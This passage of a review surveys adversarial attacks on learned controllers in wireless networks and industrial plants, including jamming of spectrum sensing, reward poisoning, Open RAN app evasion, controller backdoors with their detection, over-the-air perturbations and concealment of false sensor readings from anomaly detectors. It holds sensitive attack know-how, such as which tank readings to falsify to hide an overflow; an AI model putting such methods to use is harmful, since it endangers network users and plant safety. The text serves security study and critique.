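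The attacker can jam either the data or the short period before it. In Sagduyu and colleagues' example, the data period is nine times as long as the short one. Jamming the data in 20% of the slots reduces throughput by 19.08%. The same energy is enough to jam the short period in every slot, which reduces throughput to zero.

The comparison shows how much an attacker gains by targeting the decision instead of its result, but it is weaker evidence that learned models are vulnerable. If jamming one short period takes one unit of energy, the attacker's energy budget is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 units per slot, which is enough to jam the short period in every slot, busy or idle. The attacker then has to know when the short period occurs but doesn't need a surrogate. A conventional detector that compares the received power with a threshold would also report a busy band if the attacker transmitted strongly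 enough.

The paper also describes the short period in two ways. The introduction calls it the sensing period, when jamming makes an idle band look busy, so the base station stays silent. But the results refer to the base station's pilot signal. Jamming a pilot disrupts conventional receivers too, so only jamming the sensing period is an attack on the classifier. That attack has a timing problem, because the attacker has to make a prediction from 400 readings early enough to transmit during the same short period.

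An attacker can also corrupt the data used to retrain the controller. If the base station transmits and receives no acknowledgement, it treats its "idle" decision as a mistake and adds the example to its training data. An attacker who jams the data transmission therefore causes good readings to be mislabeled. Jamming the sensing period instead corrupts the readings. Sagduyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which both methods greatly reduced throughput after retraining. As in the two-channel example, the controller learns to avoid good transmission opportunities.

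### Jammers that learn

A jammer can also use reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the attacker listens to one channel at a time, learns which channels the victim tends to use, and jams them. Neither side knows the other's model at the start, and each retrains as the other adapts. The attacker periodically stops jamming to observe the victim's new behaviour and learn from it.

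*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) gives the attacker the same kind of neural network as the victims. At each step, the attacker either listens or jams several channels at full power, and its reward is the negative of the users' total data rate. A real attacker would have to estimate that total from outside, so the simulation probably makes learning too easy for the attacker.

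The jammer in *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attacks network slicing without access to the control channel on which the base station announces its allocations. It senses which resource blocks are in use, learns which the base station is likely to use next, and jams those. Its reward accounts for energy use, so it also learns not to transmit unnecessarily.

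These attackers need only a radio and some computing power, which makes them more realistic than an attacker who knows the victim's parameters. But a jammer that learns patterns can exploit any predictable system, including a conventional scheduler. Researchers would have to run the same jammer against a learned controller and a conventional one to find out whether learned control makes a network more vulnerable.

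### Poisoning rewards with inside knowledge

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, gave their attacker much more information. In their simulation, a radio shares a band with a licensed user and has no direct path to its receiver, so it sends its signal through a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of small elements that each shift the phase of the wave they reflect. The controller sets the phases and the transmit power. Its reward is the data rate, log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio), and it must keep the interference to the licensed user below a limit.

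The controller learns using soft actor-critic. One network chooses actions, and two others, the critics, each estimate the total future reward. Training uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that the controller has learned little about the current situation, so a false reward may have a large effect. At each step, if the gap is in the top quarter of the previous 200, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with probability p.

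Timing matters because subtracting the same amount from every reward would achieve little. In the two-channel example, taking 0.2 off both rewards still leaves A 0.3 ahead of B. An attacker has to lower the reward for some choices more than for others, or at least concentrate the errors where the controller is easiest to mislead.

With p = 0.5, the attacker changes roughly one reward in eight. This attack did more damage than one that changed every second reward on a fixed schedule, and more than an earlier method that attacks while the controller is exploring, which happens mostly at the start of training. Without an attack, enlarging the surface from 6 to 16 elements raised the data rate considerably, but the attack removed much of this gain.

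The size of the effect is uncertain because Tashman and Cherkaoui present the results as curves and call the plotted quantity the rate in some places and the reward in others. If the curves show the altered reward, part of the fall comes directly from the attack's subtraction. In the main comparison, where the attack subtracts 1.5 from about one reward in eight, that part would be about 0.19 per step.

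A transmitter could plausibly cause such a loss of reward. When the signal-to-noise ratio is high, lowering the rate by 1.5 requires multiplying the noise by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the attacker's signal has to reach the receiver with about 1.8 times the power of the noise. Knowing when to transmit is much harder, because the critics' estimates are inside the computer that trains the controller and the attacker can't read them directly from the radio signal.

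The attacker could train two critics of their own, but would need the controller's inputs, which include the channels to and from the surface. The gap between two critics also depends partly on their random starting values, so the attacker's pair would diverge at somewhat different moments. An attacker who can read the real critics and edit the rewards already has access to the training system, where they could probably do more damage by changing the policy itself. For an attacker with only a transmitter, the fixed schedule is the more realistic attack. The difference between the two attacks shows how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge.

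### Open RAN applications

Many recent studies attack controllers in Open RAN, a design for mobile networks in which different companies can supply parts of a base station and connect them through standard interfaces. Separate programs called xApps and rApps control the network. xApps make decisions within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and rApps make slower ones. Both can come from outside companies and rely on reported measurements such as throughput, signal strength and error rates.

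Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, consider an attacker who falsifies the performance reports sent to a network's controller, either by intercepting them or by taking over the equipment that sends them. They judged the likely damage rather than measuring it. They rate it as high for traffic steering, where false reports can cause bad handovers, and for energy saving, where they can make the controller switch off cells that people need. They rate it as moderate for resource allocation and beam control. In an emulation, their detector caught between 62% and 99% of randomly altered reports, with better results for larger changes and longer sequences of reports. False values designed to look normal might be harder to catch.

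Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, measured the effect on two applications. Their main attacker is another app on the same platform that can read the victim's inputs and decisions and has permission to change the shared data. This access lets the attacker train a surrogate model in the ordinary way and make exact digital changes. Gajjar and colleagues argue that the access is realistic because operators may set permissions too broadly and most platforms don't monitor apps after approval.

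The first application is an xApp that detects interference on an over-the-air test network. One version classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of signal strength over time and frequency. Computing a perturbation for each picture took 1.4 seconds with one surrogate and 4 seconds with another, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the pictures, respectively, went through unaltered. A universal perturbation removed this delay because the attacker could compute it in advance. The xApp then failed to recognise a jammer, and the network kept a fixed modulation and coding scheme instead of adapting. More data blocks failed, and throughput fell.

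The second application is an rApp that saves power by switching off extra capacity cells when demand is low. It chooses among six actions based on how much of each cell's capacity is in use. An attacker who computed the perturbation on a surrogate model caused the intended wrong action in 69% of cases and some wrong action in 90%. Using the victim's own model raised these rates to 79% and 95%. On a commercial emulator, the attack switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the remaining coverage cell, and throughput dropped sharply.

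The rApp has more time than the xApp to correct a mistake, but each mistake also lasts longer. Switching off cells raises the load on the coverage cell, and that load is one of the rApp's inputs. If the rApp received true data, it could switch the cells back on at its next decision, so the attacker has to keep falsifying the data.

An attacker inside the network can also help one outside it. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an approved user of the network's analytics service passed the data to a nearby jammer, which then transmitted only when it would do the most harm. It did about as much damage as a jammer that was always on, using much less energy.

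An attacker can gain inside access without an app. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) examines traffic steering in a network that several operators share, where one operator may not be able to trust the others' equipment.

### Backdoors in network controllers

A trained controller that an operator buys may contain a backdoor. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) showed on a real Open RAN test network that such backdoors are feasible.

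Uddin and colleagues put four kinds of backdoor into a controller that reads eight measurements over twenty time steps and chooses between two actions, one normal and one harmful. When the trigger appeared, the total reward fell from about 0.17 to about −4.7 for most of the backdoors. Almost all of this drop comes from a penalty that the researchers subtract whenever the controller chooses the harmful action. At 0.12 per step over 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty alone comes to −4.74. When they set the penalty to zero, the total reward under attack was only −0.16.

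The measurements were recordings from Colosseum, a large radio network emulator. Recordings can't respond to the controller's actions, so the experiment shows that the triggers worked but not how they would affect a network. The proposed defence removes patterns that don't occur in normal measurements. It fully restored the reward when the trigger consisted of such patterns, but largely failed against three of the four backdoors when the trigger resembled normal data.

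*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses an interactive simulation of a network. The controller assigns phones to base stations and divides the transmit power, and the attacker controls one phone. The researchers planted a backdoor during training by mixing 500 poisoned episodes with 2,000 normal ones. When the attacker's phone later sends a particular sequence of measurements over about ten steps, the controller disrupts another phone's connection, even though that phone's signal had been stable. The attacker needs no access to the controller at this stage, but someone must have planted the backdoor earlier.

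A trigger spread over several steps is hard to find because each measurement can look normal on its own. To find it, the defender runs the controller in a simulator and tries different sequences of measurements from one phone. The sequences are chosen with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go, which concentrates on sequences that have already lowered the reward. The defender finally checks whether a suspicious sequence reliably disrupts a connection. The defender doesn't need to see the controller's parameters.

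Chen and colleagues compared this with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to find triggers. Each search could use up to 1,000 simulated episodes. The table gives the share of searches that found a working trigger, for backdoors that respond to their trigger almost always, sometimes or rarely.

| How often the backdoor responds | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
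|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Sometimes | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Rarely | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

The new method is far better at finding backdoors that rarely respond, which are also the hardest to notice in ordinary tests. About a quarter of its searches of these controllers still found nothing. A second independent search would raise the chance of detection to about 93% if all the controllers were equally hard to search, but results varied considerably between them. Detection was also harder for phones near a base station, because a strong normal signal hid the backdoor's effect.

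Once the defender has found a trigger, the same planning method can protect the running network. If a phone's measurements are close to a known trigger, the defence simulates several alternatives to the controller's chosen action and takes the best one. Otherwise it keeps the controller's action. In the simulations, this kept the average data rate above 11.5 GB/s, compared with 12.1 GB/s for a controller without a backdoor.

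Each correction took an average of 26.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. This is fast enough for most xApps, but not for those that decide every 10 milliseconds. The planner also needs a simulator to predict how the network will respond. In the tests, a simulator also replaced the real network, so the planner's predictions were probably much better than they would be in practice. The planner can react only to triggers that the search has found.

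### Game-playing agents that see images

Backdoor research on learned controllers often uses video games, in which the agent sees the screen and the trigger is a small patch of pixels. Chen and colleagues tested such triggers in the Atari games Pong and Breakout. They stopped each Pong game after one point. A backdoored agent averaged 1.00 without the patch. With the patch it averaged 0.03, losing nearly as many points as it won. Their defence raised that score to 0.95.

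To add a patch to the screen, an attacker has to change the agent's input directly, as in other digital attacks on images. Chen and colleagues' simulated robots are more like the radio case. Two robots compete, and a certain sequence of movements by the opponent triggers the victim's backdoor. The victim observes these movements as part of the game, so the opponent doesn't have to hack anything. Similarly, a phone can trigger a backdoor in a network's controller by sending unusual measurements.

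The inputs also differ in size. The Atari screen has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, while Uddin and colleagues' controller receives 160 numbers. By the earlier linear argument, a designed perturbation would be √7,056 = 84 times as effective as noise on the screen, but only √160, or about 13, times as effective on the network measurements. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, but the difference is a reason not to apply results from games directly to controllers with small inputs. A controller that takes spectrograms as input is closer to a game-playing agent in input size.

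Games also restart after a lost point, with the ball back in the middle, but a network keeps running with whatever power levels, connections and queues the last decision produced. A simulation that resets after a few dozen steps can therefore miss slow damage or a slow recovery.

### What simulators leave out

A real network can restrict what a learned controller may do. For example, an operator could forbid the power-saving rApp from switching off a cell whose load is above a certain level. The attack on that rApp would then fail unless the attacker also falsified the data the rule relies on. A 3 dB limit on power changes would hold the misreporting phone in the first example to twice the normal power instead of ten times. The limit in Tashman and Cherkaoui's simulation protects only the licensed user, not the controller's own data rate.

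Fallback rules can help a network recover. If the agent in the two-channel example had to retry every channel once in 20 transmissions, it would return to A after about 40 transmissions. A controller could also switch to a conventional algorithm when its results become unusually poor. But attackers can exploit fallback rules by triggering them. In the spectrum-sharing attack, a safety rule keeps the base station silent when it detects radar, and the attacker silences the station by triggering that rule when it shouldn't apply.

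Simulators usually include only one learned controller, while an Open RAN platform may run several that affect one another. An attack on a power-saving rApp could overload a cell, and a traffic-steering xApp might then move phones to neighbouring cells. This could relieve the overload or spread it, depending on how much spare capacity the neighbours have.

Engineers also monitor real networks. They would probably notice if capacity cells switched off at a busy time, and they could restart the cells or disable the app. They are less likely to notice a data rate that is a few per cent too low. A short attack can also be over before anyone has time to respond, because an xApp that decides ten times a second makes 3,000 decisions in five minutes.

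## Radio experiments with real transmitters

A real radio transmission is subject to every physical effect on the signal, including those that the designers of a simulated attack left out. Six studies published between 2020 and 2026 either used radio hardware or described their attacks as practical or physical. Researchers transmitted an attack signal in only four of the six, and at least three of those four also took some of their main results from recordings or simulated channels.

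### Replaying another radio's signal

In 2020, Restuccia and colleagues tested whether one radio could pass for another. They had five radios of the same model send identical Wi-Fi signals to a receiver, and trained a neural network to tell the radios apart by the traces their electronics left in the signal. The network identified the right radio 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then tried to impersonate these radios using five others. When the second five sent their own signals, the network mistook them for the radios they were meant to imitate 20% of the time, no more than chance.

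Replaying a recording of a victim's transmission fooled the classifier only 30% of the time, even though the recording contains the victim's traces. A perfect copy would have succeeded about 59% of the time, as often as the classifier recognised the victims themselves. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the difference to the channel. The recording carries the effects of the path from the victim to the eavesdropper, and retransmitting it adds those of the path from the attacker to the receiver. The attacker's equipment also leaves its own traces, and the researchers did not separate the two causes.

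They then trained a network called FIRNet to reshape the attacker's signal. It works as a filter, replacing each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and a few earlier ones. Reflections alter a signal in the same way mathematically, so a filter can partly correct for the channel as well as imitate a device's traces. During training, the attacker transmits reshaped signals, learns what probability the classifier gave each device, and adjusts the weights. With tight limits on the weights, the classifier assigned every signal to the same device. With looser limits the attack succeeded 79% of the time, and with the loosest limits and a longer filter it succeeded 97% of the time.

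The classifier therefore matched forgeries to the devices they imitated more reliably than it identified the real devices, perhaps because the filter exaggerated the features the classifier relied on most. But FIRNet used the classifier's probability for each identity, which a receiver has no reason to send to an unknown transmitter. An attacker might learn from acknowledgements whether a forgery had worked, but that is much less information. Replay, at 30%, is a fairer baseline than noise, which contains no message for the receiver to decode.

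Restuccia and colleagues also studied interference with another device's transmission, but only with simulated fading. They attacked a classifier that identified 24 modulation schemes with 60% accuracy. Without fading, the attack cut accuracy to about a third of its original level. When the attacker's signal was strong but faded, accuracy fell to about half its original level.

### RAFA

Liu and colleagues built an attack system called RAFA and used it to transmit perturbations against a model called FIRE. In many mobile networks, base stations and phones transmit on different frequencies. To aim several antennas at a phone, the base station needs to know the channel towards the phone, which the phone normally measures and reports. FIRE predicts this channel from the channel in the opposite direction, so the phone doesn't have to send reports. If the prediction is wrong, the signals from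 the antennas combine less well at the phone and the data rate falls.

FIRE's input is a channel estimate that the base station makes from the preamble, a fixed sequence of pilots at the start of each packet. If an attacker transmits during the preamble, the attacker's signal becomes part of the estimate. The preamble is public, so the only part of the input the attacker doesn't know is the client's channel. RAFA deals with this by computing one universal perturbation for many recorded channels. It also accounts for the corrections that the base station makes before it runs the model, and replaces those that have no useful gradient with smooth approximations.

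RAFA transmits the same perturbation repeatedly instead of synchronising with the client, so some part of the signal always overlaps the preamble. Because the signal repeats, an unknown delay and an unknown clock offset both become unknown phases, which the averaging described earlier takes into account. RAFA estimates its own channel from the router's beacons, relying on reciprocity.

The researchers tested it in a laboratory of 10 by 7 metres, full of metal cupboards and other reflectors. The base station was a commercial Wi-Fi router with four antennas. The client moved between 16 positions while the attacker stayed in one place. Liu and colleagues had rebuilt FIRE from its published description and trained it on measurements from the same room, and the attacker knew FIRE's parameters.

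Without an attack, the predicted channel had a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.8 dB. RAFA lowered it by 4.1 dB and Gaussian noise by 2.1 dB, although a ratio elsewhere in the paper implies 1.9 dB for the noise. The data rate the link could support fell by 27% under RAFA, 13% under noise, and 14% under a universal perturbation computed without the physical effects.

The comparison with noise isn't quite fair, because Liu and colleagues matched the signals' largest values and not their average power. RAFA's signal used most of what the limit allowed and averaged 4.7% of the client's power at the router, or about 13 dB below it. They don't report the noise's average power, but if the limit were three standard deviations of the noise, the noise would average a ninth of the power of a signal that stayed at the limit. The ordinary universal perturbation is probably a better match for RAFA in power,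 since an algorithm also optimised it up to the limit. RAFA lowered the prediction's quality 2.2 times as much as that perturbation did, so modelling the physical effects probably mattered, even if the advantage over noise is uncertain.

RAFA seems to have lost little of its effect between simulation and hardware. With the limit set at 25% of the client's average amplitude, it lowered the prediction's quality by 7.4 dB over the air and by about 6.2 dB in a simulation based on recordings. The two tests used different data, so the difference between them means little, but they show no sign of a large loss on hardware. In another simulation with recordings, an attacker who didn't know FIRE's parameters did only 0.5 dB less damage than one who did. But that attacker trained a surrogate on measurements from the same laboratory, which a stranger might not be able to collect.

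RAFA's best-known result, an attack on DLoc, was simulated. DLoc is a model that locates a device from signals at four routers with four antennas each. Its designers had collected their data with a robot, which Liu and colleagues didn't have, so they simulated the attack on the designers' recordings. RAFA added 71 centimetres to DLoc's median error of 1.04 metres. The paper's introduction gives an increase of 2 centimetres for noise, but the results section gives 8 centimetres for noise and 2 for the ordinary universal perturbation. The attack also used a strong signal. With one antenna against the routers' sixteen, RAFA transmitted at 52% of the client's power, or 3 dB less.

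### Learned links that carry images, video, speech and text

RAFA targets a known preamble, so it doesn't directly apply to a learned end-to-end link, where the attacker has to disturb symbols that depend on unknown data. *Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) attacks such links, which use a different pair of networks for images, video, speech or text.

The attacker in Magmaw knows the general type of network, the standard transmission method, the possible coding rates, and the range of channels the attack signal may pass through. The attacker doesn't know which kind of data is being transmitted, how the transmitter maps it to symbols and subcarriers, or what the legitimate channel is like, and can't query the target or see its output. Unlike RAFA, Magmaw doesn't need an exact estimate of the attacker's own channel.

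Because so much is unknown, the attacker trains surrogate links for all four kinds of data on public datasets. The attacker then trains another network to generate perturbations that do damage on average across the surrogates and across different modulation schemes, coding rates, channels, delays and phases. The training also rewards varied perturbations, because a defender could learn to recognise one that never changes.

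Chang and colleagues set the perturbation 10 to 20 dB below the received signal, or between 1% and 10% of its power. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of quality, fell by up to 8.04 dB for images and 8.29 dB for video. A loss of 8 dB means the average squared error of the pixels grew about sixfold. Received text contained serious errors of grammar and meaning. Models that used the received data to recognise human activities or events failed in up to 91.2% of cases. The attack still reduced image quality by up to 5.88 dB when the images were encrypted, because it damages the signal and doesn't need to read the content.

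In one test with real radios, images arrived at 33.3 dB without the attack and at 25.8 dB with it. This 7.5 dB loss is close to the largest reported for images, so the attack can work through real hardware. But a comparison with a clean link doesn't show how much of the loss would also have occurred with noise of equal power.

### Fingerprinting LoRa devices

LoRa is a low-power, long-range radio technology for devices such as sensors and meters. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded packets from twenty real LoRa devices, each two metres from the receiver with nothing in between. The target classifier told ten of the devices apart. The attacker trained a surrogate classifier of a different type on the other ten and used it to compute a universal perturbation.

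The researchers also modelled the attacker's reaction time. A LoRa packet starts with eight copies of the same short signal. The attacker needs the first two to detect the packet and up to another millisecond to start transmitting, so the perturbation covers only the rest. The classifier still misidentified 81.7% of packets when the perturbation was 18 dB weaker than the signal, compared with about 0.4% for noise of equal power.

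This attack can make the classifier misidentify at most about 90% of packets, because a strong universal perturbation makes every packet look as if it came from the same device, and one packet in ten really does come from that device. The attacker therefore can't choose which device the packets appear to come from. In a separate test, an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier made 98.9% of packets look as if they came from a chosen device, but the perturbation was only 5 dB weaker than the signal.

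Ma and colleagues added these perturbations to a spectrogram rather than transmitting them. By that point, the receiver had corrected the signal's timing and frequency and removed much of the channel's effect. A real attacker would need a radio signal that produces the same change after these steps, and such a signal may not exist. The −18 dB figure compares powers within the spectrogram, so it doesn't measure how strong the attacker's transmitter must be. The researchers chose this approach to study the worst case. Their attacker knows almost nothing about the victim's model and devices but has perfect access to the model's input.

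This also helps explain why the perturbations lasted so long. One computed from data recorded in August worked about as well on packets from the following December and January. RAFA has to compute a new perturbation whenever the attacker's channel changes, but the attacker in the LoRa tests had no channel.

### A backdoor in the amplifier

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes an attack that uses distortion from a transmitter's power amplifier as its trigger. An amplifier has a maximum output and flattens any peaks above it. While training data is being collected, the attacker finds samples just below this maximum and pushes them over it. The resulting distortion spreads across all the subcarriers, where it looks much like the ordinary distortion already present. The attacker labels the distorted samples with a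 modulation scheme of their choice, and the classifier learns to associate the distortion with that scheme. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker transmits an imitation of the distortion at the same time as someone else's signal.

Salmi and Bogucka simulated the whole process, using a formula in place of the amplifier. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training symbols, the classifier assigned about 95% of the triggered signals to the scheme the attacker chose. Two earlier backdoors, which edit the stored dataset, needed 12% and 15% to reach the same rate. Accuracy on signals without the trigger stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

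The researchers present the attack as more practical because the attacker doesn't have to change the recorded signals in a protected dataset. But the attacker still has to control the training transmissions and change their labels, which probably requires an insider. When testing the backdoor, the researchers added the trigger directly to the received signals without passing it through the attacker's own channel. They cite earlier work in which fading did not affect triggers, but that work used phase shifts as the trigger. It is still an open question whether a real receiver would respond to imitated amplifier distortion from a separate transmitter.

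### Misleading Wi-Fi activity recognition

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack to protect people's privacy. (This lead author is a different Kim from the one who worked on the channel-aware attacks described earlier.) A device on a home network can infer from CSI whether someone in the room is walking, sitting down or falling. In the paper's system, GRAW, the router alters its preamble so that the device estimates the wrong CSI.

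The physics is much easier than for RAFA. Suppose the router sends x + b instead of the usual preamble x. The device divides what it receives by x, so its estimate of the channel h becomes

h (x + b) / x = h (1 + b/x)

The same transmitter sends the perturbation b and the rest of the signal, so both pass through the same channel and arrive at exactly the same time. There is no second channel to estimate and no difference between clocks.

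The remaining difficulty is that the router has to choose each perturbation before the person's next movement, while an activity recogniser typically analyses about two seconds of CSI at once. The researchers first used a surrogate recogniser to compute perturbations for complete recordings. They then trained a second network to imitate those perturbations from only the five most recent CSI measurements. The method requires labelled recordings of the same activities, but no information about the device's model.

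Most of the results come from CSI recorded in five environments and tested on seven recognisers. Of the methods a router could use, only GRAW reduced the accuracy of all seven to chance. Kim and colleagues also ran it live between two radios in one room. When the perturbation was 4 dB below the preamble, the recogniser lost more than half its accuracy, while 99.7% of data packets still arrived. At −2 dB, its accuracy fell to chance. The live results closely matched the recorded ones, though the live attack was slightly more effective at low power.

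These perturbations are large. The study compares amplitudes, and by the usual conversion a perturbation at −4 dB has 63% of the preamble's amplitude, or 40% of its power. Most packets survive because the router leaves the data itself unchanged. At −3 dB, 3.7% of packets failed. When a packet fails, nearly half of its bits are wrong because the device uses the same false channel estimate to decode everything after the preamble.

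The researchers compared GRAW with other computed attacks but not with random changes to the preamble. A router could make random changes without any training, so comparing them with GRAW would show whether training GRAW's networks is worthwhile. GRAW's protection could also disable a fall alarm that the residents had installed themselves. At −3 dB, one recogniser missed nearly every fall but still recognised much of the running.

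### Comparing the gains over noise

The table lists the main results and what the researchers compared them with.

| Study and target | Was the attack on the air? | Effect of the attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restuccia and colleagues, fingerprinting | Yes | 97% of impersonations succeeded | 30% for replay |
| Liu and colleagues, channel prediction | Yes | Quality fell by 4.1 dB | About 2 dB for noise |
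| Liu and colleagues, localisation | No, recorded channels | Error grew by 71 cm | 8 cm for noise (2 cm in the introduction) |
| Chang and colleagues, learned links | Yes, in at least one image test | Image quality fell by up to 8 dB | Clean link |
| Ma and colleagues, LoRa fingerprinting | No, recorded packets | 81.7% of packets misidentified | 0.4% for noise |
| Salmi and Bogucka, modulation backdoor | No, simulated signals | About 95% of triggers worked | Earlier backdoors needed more altered data |
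| Kim and colleagues, activity recognition | Yes, in the live test | Accuracy more than halved | Other computed attacks |

Computed attacks did about twice as much harm as noise to the channel predictor, about nine times as much to the localisation model, and about 200 times as much to the LoRa classifier. Only the channel predictor result comes from a real transmission, but the physical channel explains just part of the difference between these ratios. A channel predictor works with continuous quantities, so even mild noise makes its output somewhat worse. Noise changes a classifier's output only if it pushes an input across the boundary between two classes. The LoRa classifier made almost no errors under noise, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large ratio.

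A better measure is the extra power that noise needs to do the same damage, and RAFA's results allow a rough estimate of it. With a limit of 15%, RAFA's signal lowered the prediction's quality by 2.1 dB, about as much as noise did with a limit of 20%. Noise therefore needed (20/15)² = 1.8 times the peak power, or 2.5 dB more. In the simulations described earlier, Flowers and colleagues found a gap of 8 dB for a modulation classifier, and Saini and colleagues found 8.5 dB for a neural receiver. Hardware probably explains some of the difference, but the choice of target, the single antenna and the way Liu and colleagues matched the noise may also contribute.

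How a perturbation reaches the receiver seems to matter more than whether the test is live. GRAW lost almost none of its effect on real radios because its perturbation travels with the legitimate signal. A replayed recording lost most of its effect. RAFA's perturbation, designed using models of the channel and the clocks, remained effective, while one that ignored them had little more effect than noise.

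### Small rooms and short tests

Liu and colleagues had each method transmit for 10 seconds at a time and collected 8,000 channel estimates per method at each of the 16 client positions. That gives a precise average for their laboratory, but it can't show how the result varies between buildings or attacker positions, because they tested only one laboratory and one attacker position. The other studies are also small. One had five target radios, and another had six volunteers in the live room.

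Distance is a bigger problem because no two points in the laboratory are more than about 12 metres apart, so an attacker can easily reach the router with a twentieth of the client's power. Outdoors, even in free space, a signal from an attacker 500 metres from a base station loses 14 dB more than one from a phone 100 metres away. Base stations may also have dozens of antennas instead of four, and vehicles and people constantly change the channel.

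The targets were research prototypes without the safeguards that a commercial system might have. For instance, an operator could compare FIRE's predictions with occasional reports from phones and stop using the model if the two disagreed. A short test can also understate the threat, because an attacker might spend weeks collecting data, try several positions, or wait until the channel was favourable.

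### Whether jamming makes these attacks pointless

An attacker with a transmitter can jam the link without needing surrogate models, recordings or channel estimates. Liu and colleagues and Chang and colleagues exclude jamming from their studies, arguing that jammers typically need high power and disrupt the band so obviously that its owner will react, while a computed signal can be weaker and harm only the learned model.

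The evidence on power is mixed. Chang and colleagues cite attacks that replace a legitimate signal with a false one, which need between 3.4 dB less and 3 dB more power than the original. Their own perturbations are 10 to 20 dB weaker than the signal, and RAFA's attack on FIRE was about 13 dB weaker, but the attack on DLoc was only 3 dB weaker. Noise did about half as much damage to FIRE as RAFA did, so a jammer with a little more power could probably do as much damage as RAFA.

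An attack can be selective about which device it targets or which function of a device it disables. Chang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could read the address at the start of each packet and attack only one device. A jammer can do that too, by staying silent until the right packet begins, but it is much harder for a jammer to disable one function and leave the others working. GRAW did this when it disrupted activity recognition and let nearly all the data through. In the LoRa recordings, noise as strong as the computed perturbation had almost no effect on the classifier.

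Nobody has shown that these attacks would go unnoticed, and none of the studies had an operator or an interference monitor look for the attacker. An operator could mistake a data rate that falls by a quarter for poor reception. Error correction would not necessarily hide the problem, because a code chosen for one signal-to-noise ratio may fail at a lower one. When reception is good, even a perturbation far weaker than the signal can stand out above the noise. RAFA also repeats the same pattern continuously, which could make its transmitter easier to find than a jammer that sends short bursts.

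Jamming is the better choice for an attacker who only wants to interrupt service, and the recorded incidents discussed in a later section involve jamming. But it can't make a receiver accept a false identity, or make a model give a particular wrong answer while the link keeps working. FIRNet's forged fingerprints are the best example among these experiments of what jamming can't do, since a jammer of any power could only have stopped the receiver from identifying anyone.

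## Experiments on industrial plants, vehicles and power systems

The main obstacle for a radio attacker is the channel, but for an attacker on an industrial plant it is often the physics of the plant, because false readings have to be consistent with the true ones. A plant's sensors report to small controllers, which pass the readings over a network to a central computer. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, point out that many devices on these networks are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. Anyone who gets into the network can therefore replace a reading with an exact number, just as a phone in a radio network can report a false one.

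An attacker can also disturb a sensor directly or change the surroundings it measures. The survey *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) found far fewer studies of evasion in cyber-physical systems than in vision or language. It left out white-box attacks because they are less realistic in working plants, but several of the experiments below assume a white-box attacker.

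### Checking readings against each other

A detector can look for attacks by predicting what a sensor should read and comparing the prediction with the measurement. The difference is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual passes a threshold. For a tank with vertical walls, conservation of mass gives the prediction:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the base

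Suppose a tank's base is 2 square metres, the inflow is 0.10 cubic metres a minute, and one outlet pump removes 0.05 cubic metres a minute while a second is on standby. The level should rise by (0.10 − 0.05)/2 = 0.025 metres, or 2.5 centimetres, each minute. The detector allows a mismatch of 0.5 centimetres and also checks that the outflow is 0.05 cubic metres a minute for each running pump. An attacker has opened the inlet and wants the tank to overflow while its level appears steady.

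| Readings the attacker falsifies | Predicted rise per minute | Reported rise per minute | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm | No |
| Level | 2.5 cm | 0 cm | Yes, the mismatch is 2.5 cm |
| Level and outflow | 0 cm | 0 cm | Yes, one pump can't move 0.10 |
| Level, outflow and the standby pump's status | 0 cm | 0 cm | No |

With three false readings, all the readings agree with one another while the true level rises by half a metre in 20 minutes. No detector, learned or not, could find the attack from these readings alone. A level sensor in the next tank could reveal it, because the extra water never arrives there, so the attacker would have to falsify that sensor too. *PIA* (2026) likewise describes the need to keep many linked readings consistent as the main strength of physics-based detection. The main drawback of such detection is that engineers have to model each plant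 by hand.

The attacker could also stay within the tolerance. If the true level rises by 2.5 centimetres a minute and the false reading rises by 2.1, the mismatch is 0.4 centimetres each minute, but after an hour the reading is 24 centimetres too low. A detector can catch this by adding up the mismatches over time instead of testing each one separately.

Learned detectors avoid the hand-built model. The one that Erba and colleagues attacked is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Training uses only normal readings, so the network should reconstruct normal readings well and unusual combinations badly. The residual is

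error = average over all sensors of (reconstructed reading − reported reading)²

The detector raises an alarm if the error, averaged over the last few time steps, exceeds a threshold set at the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. Averaging over sensors makes the detector simple but dilutes a large error in a single sensor's reading.

### Hiding an attack on a water system

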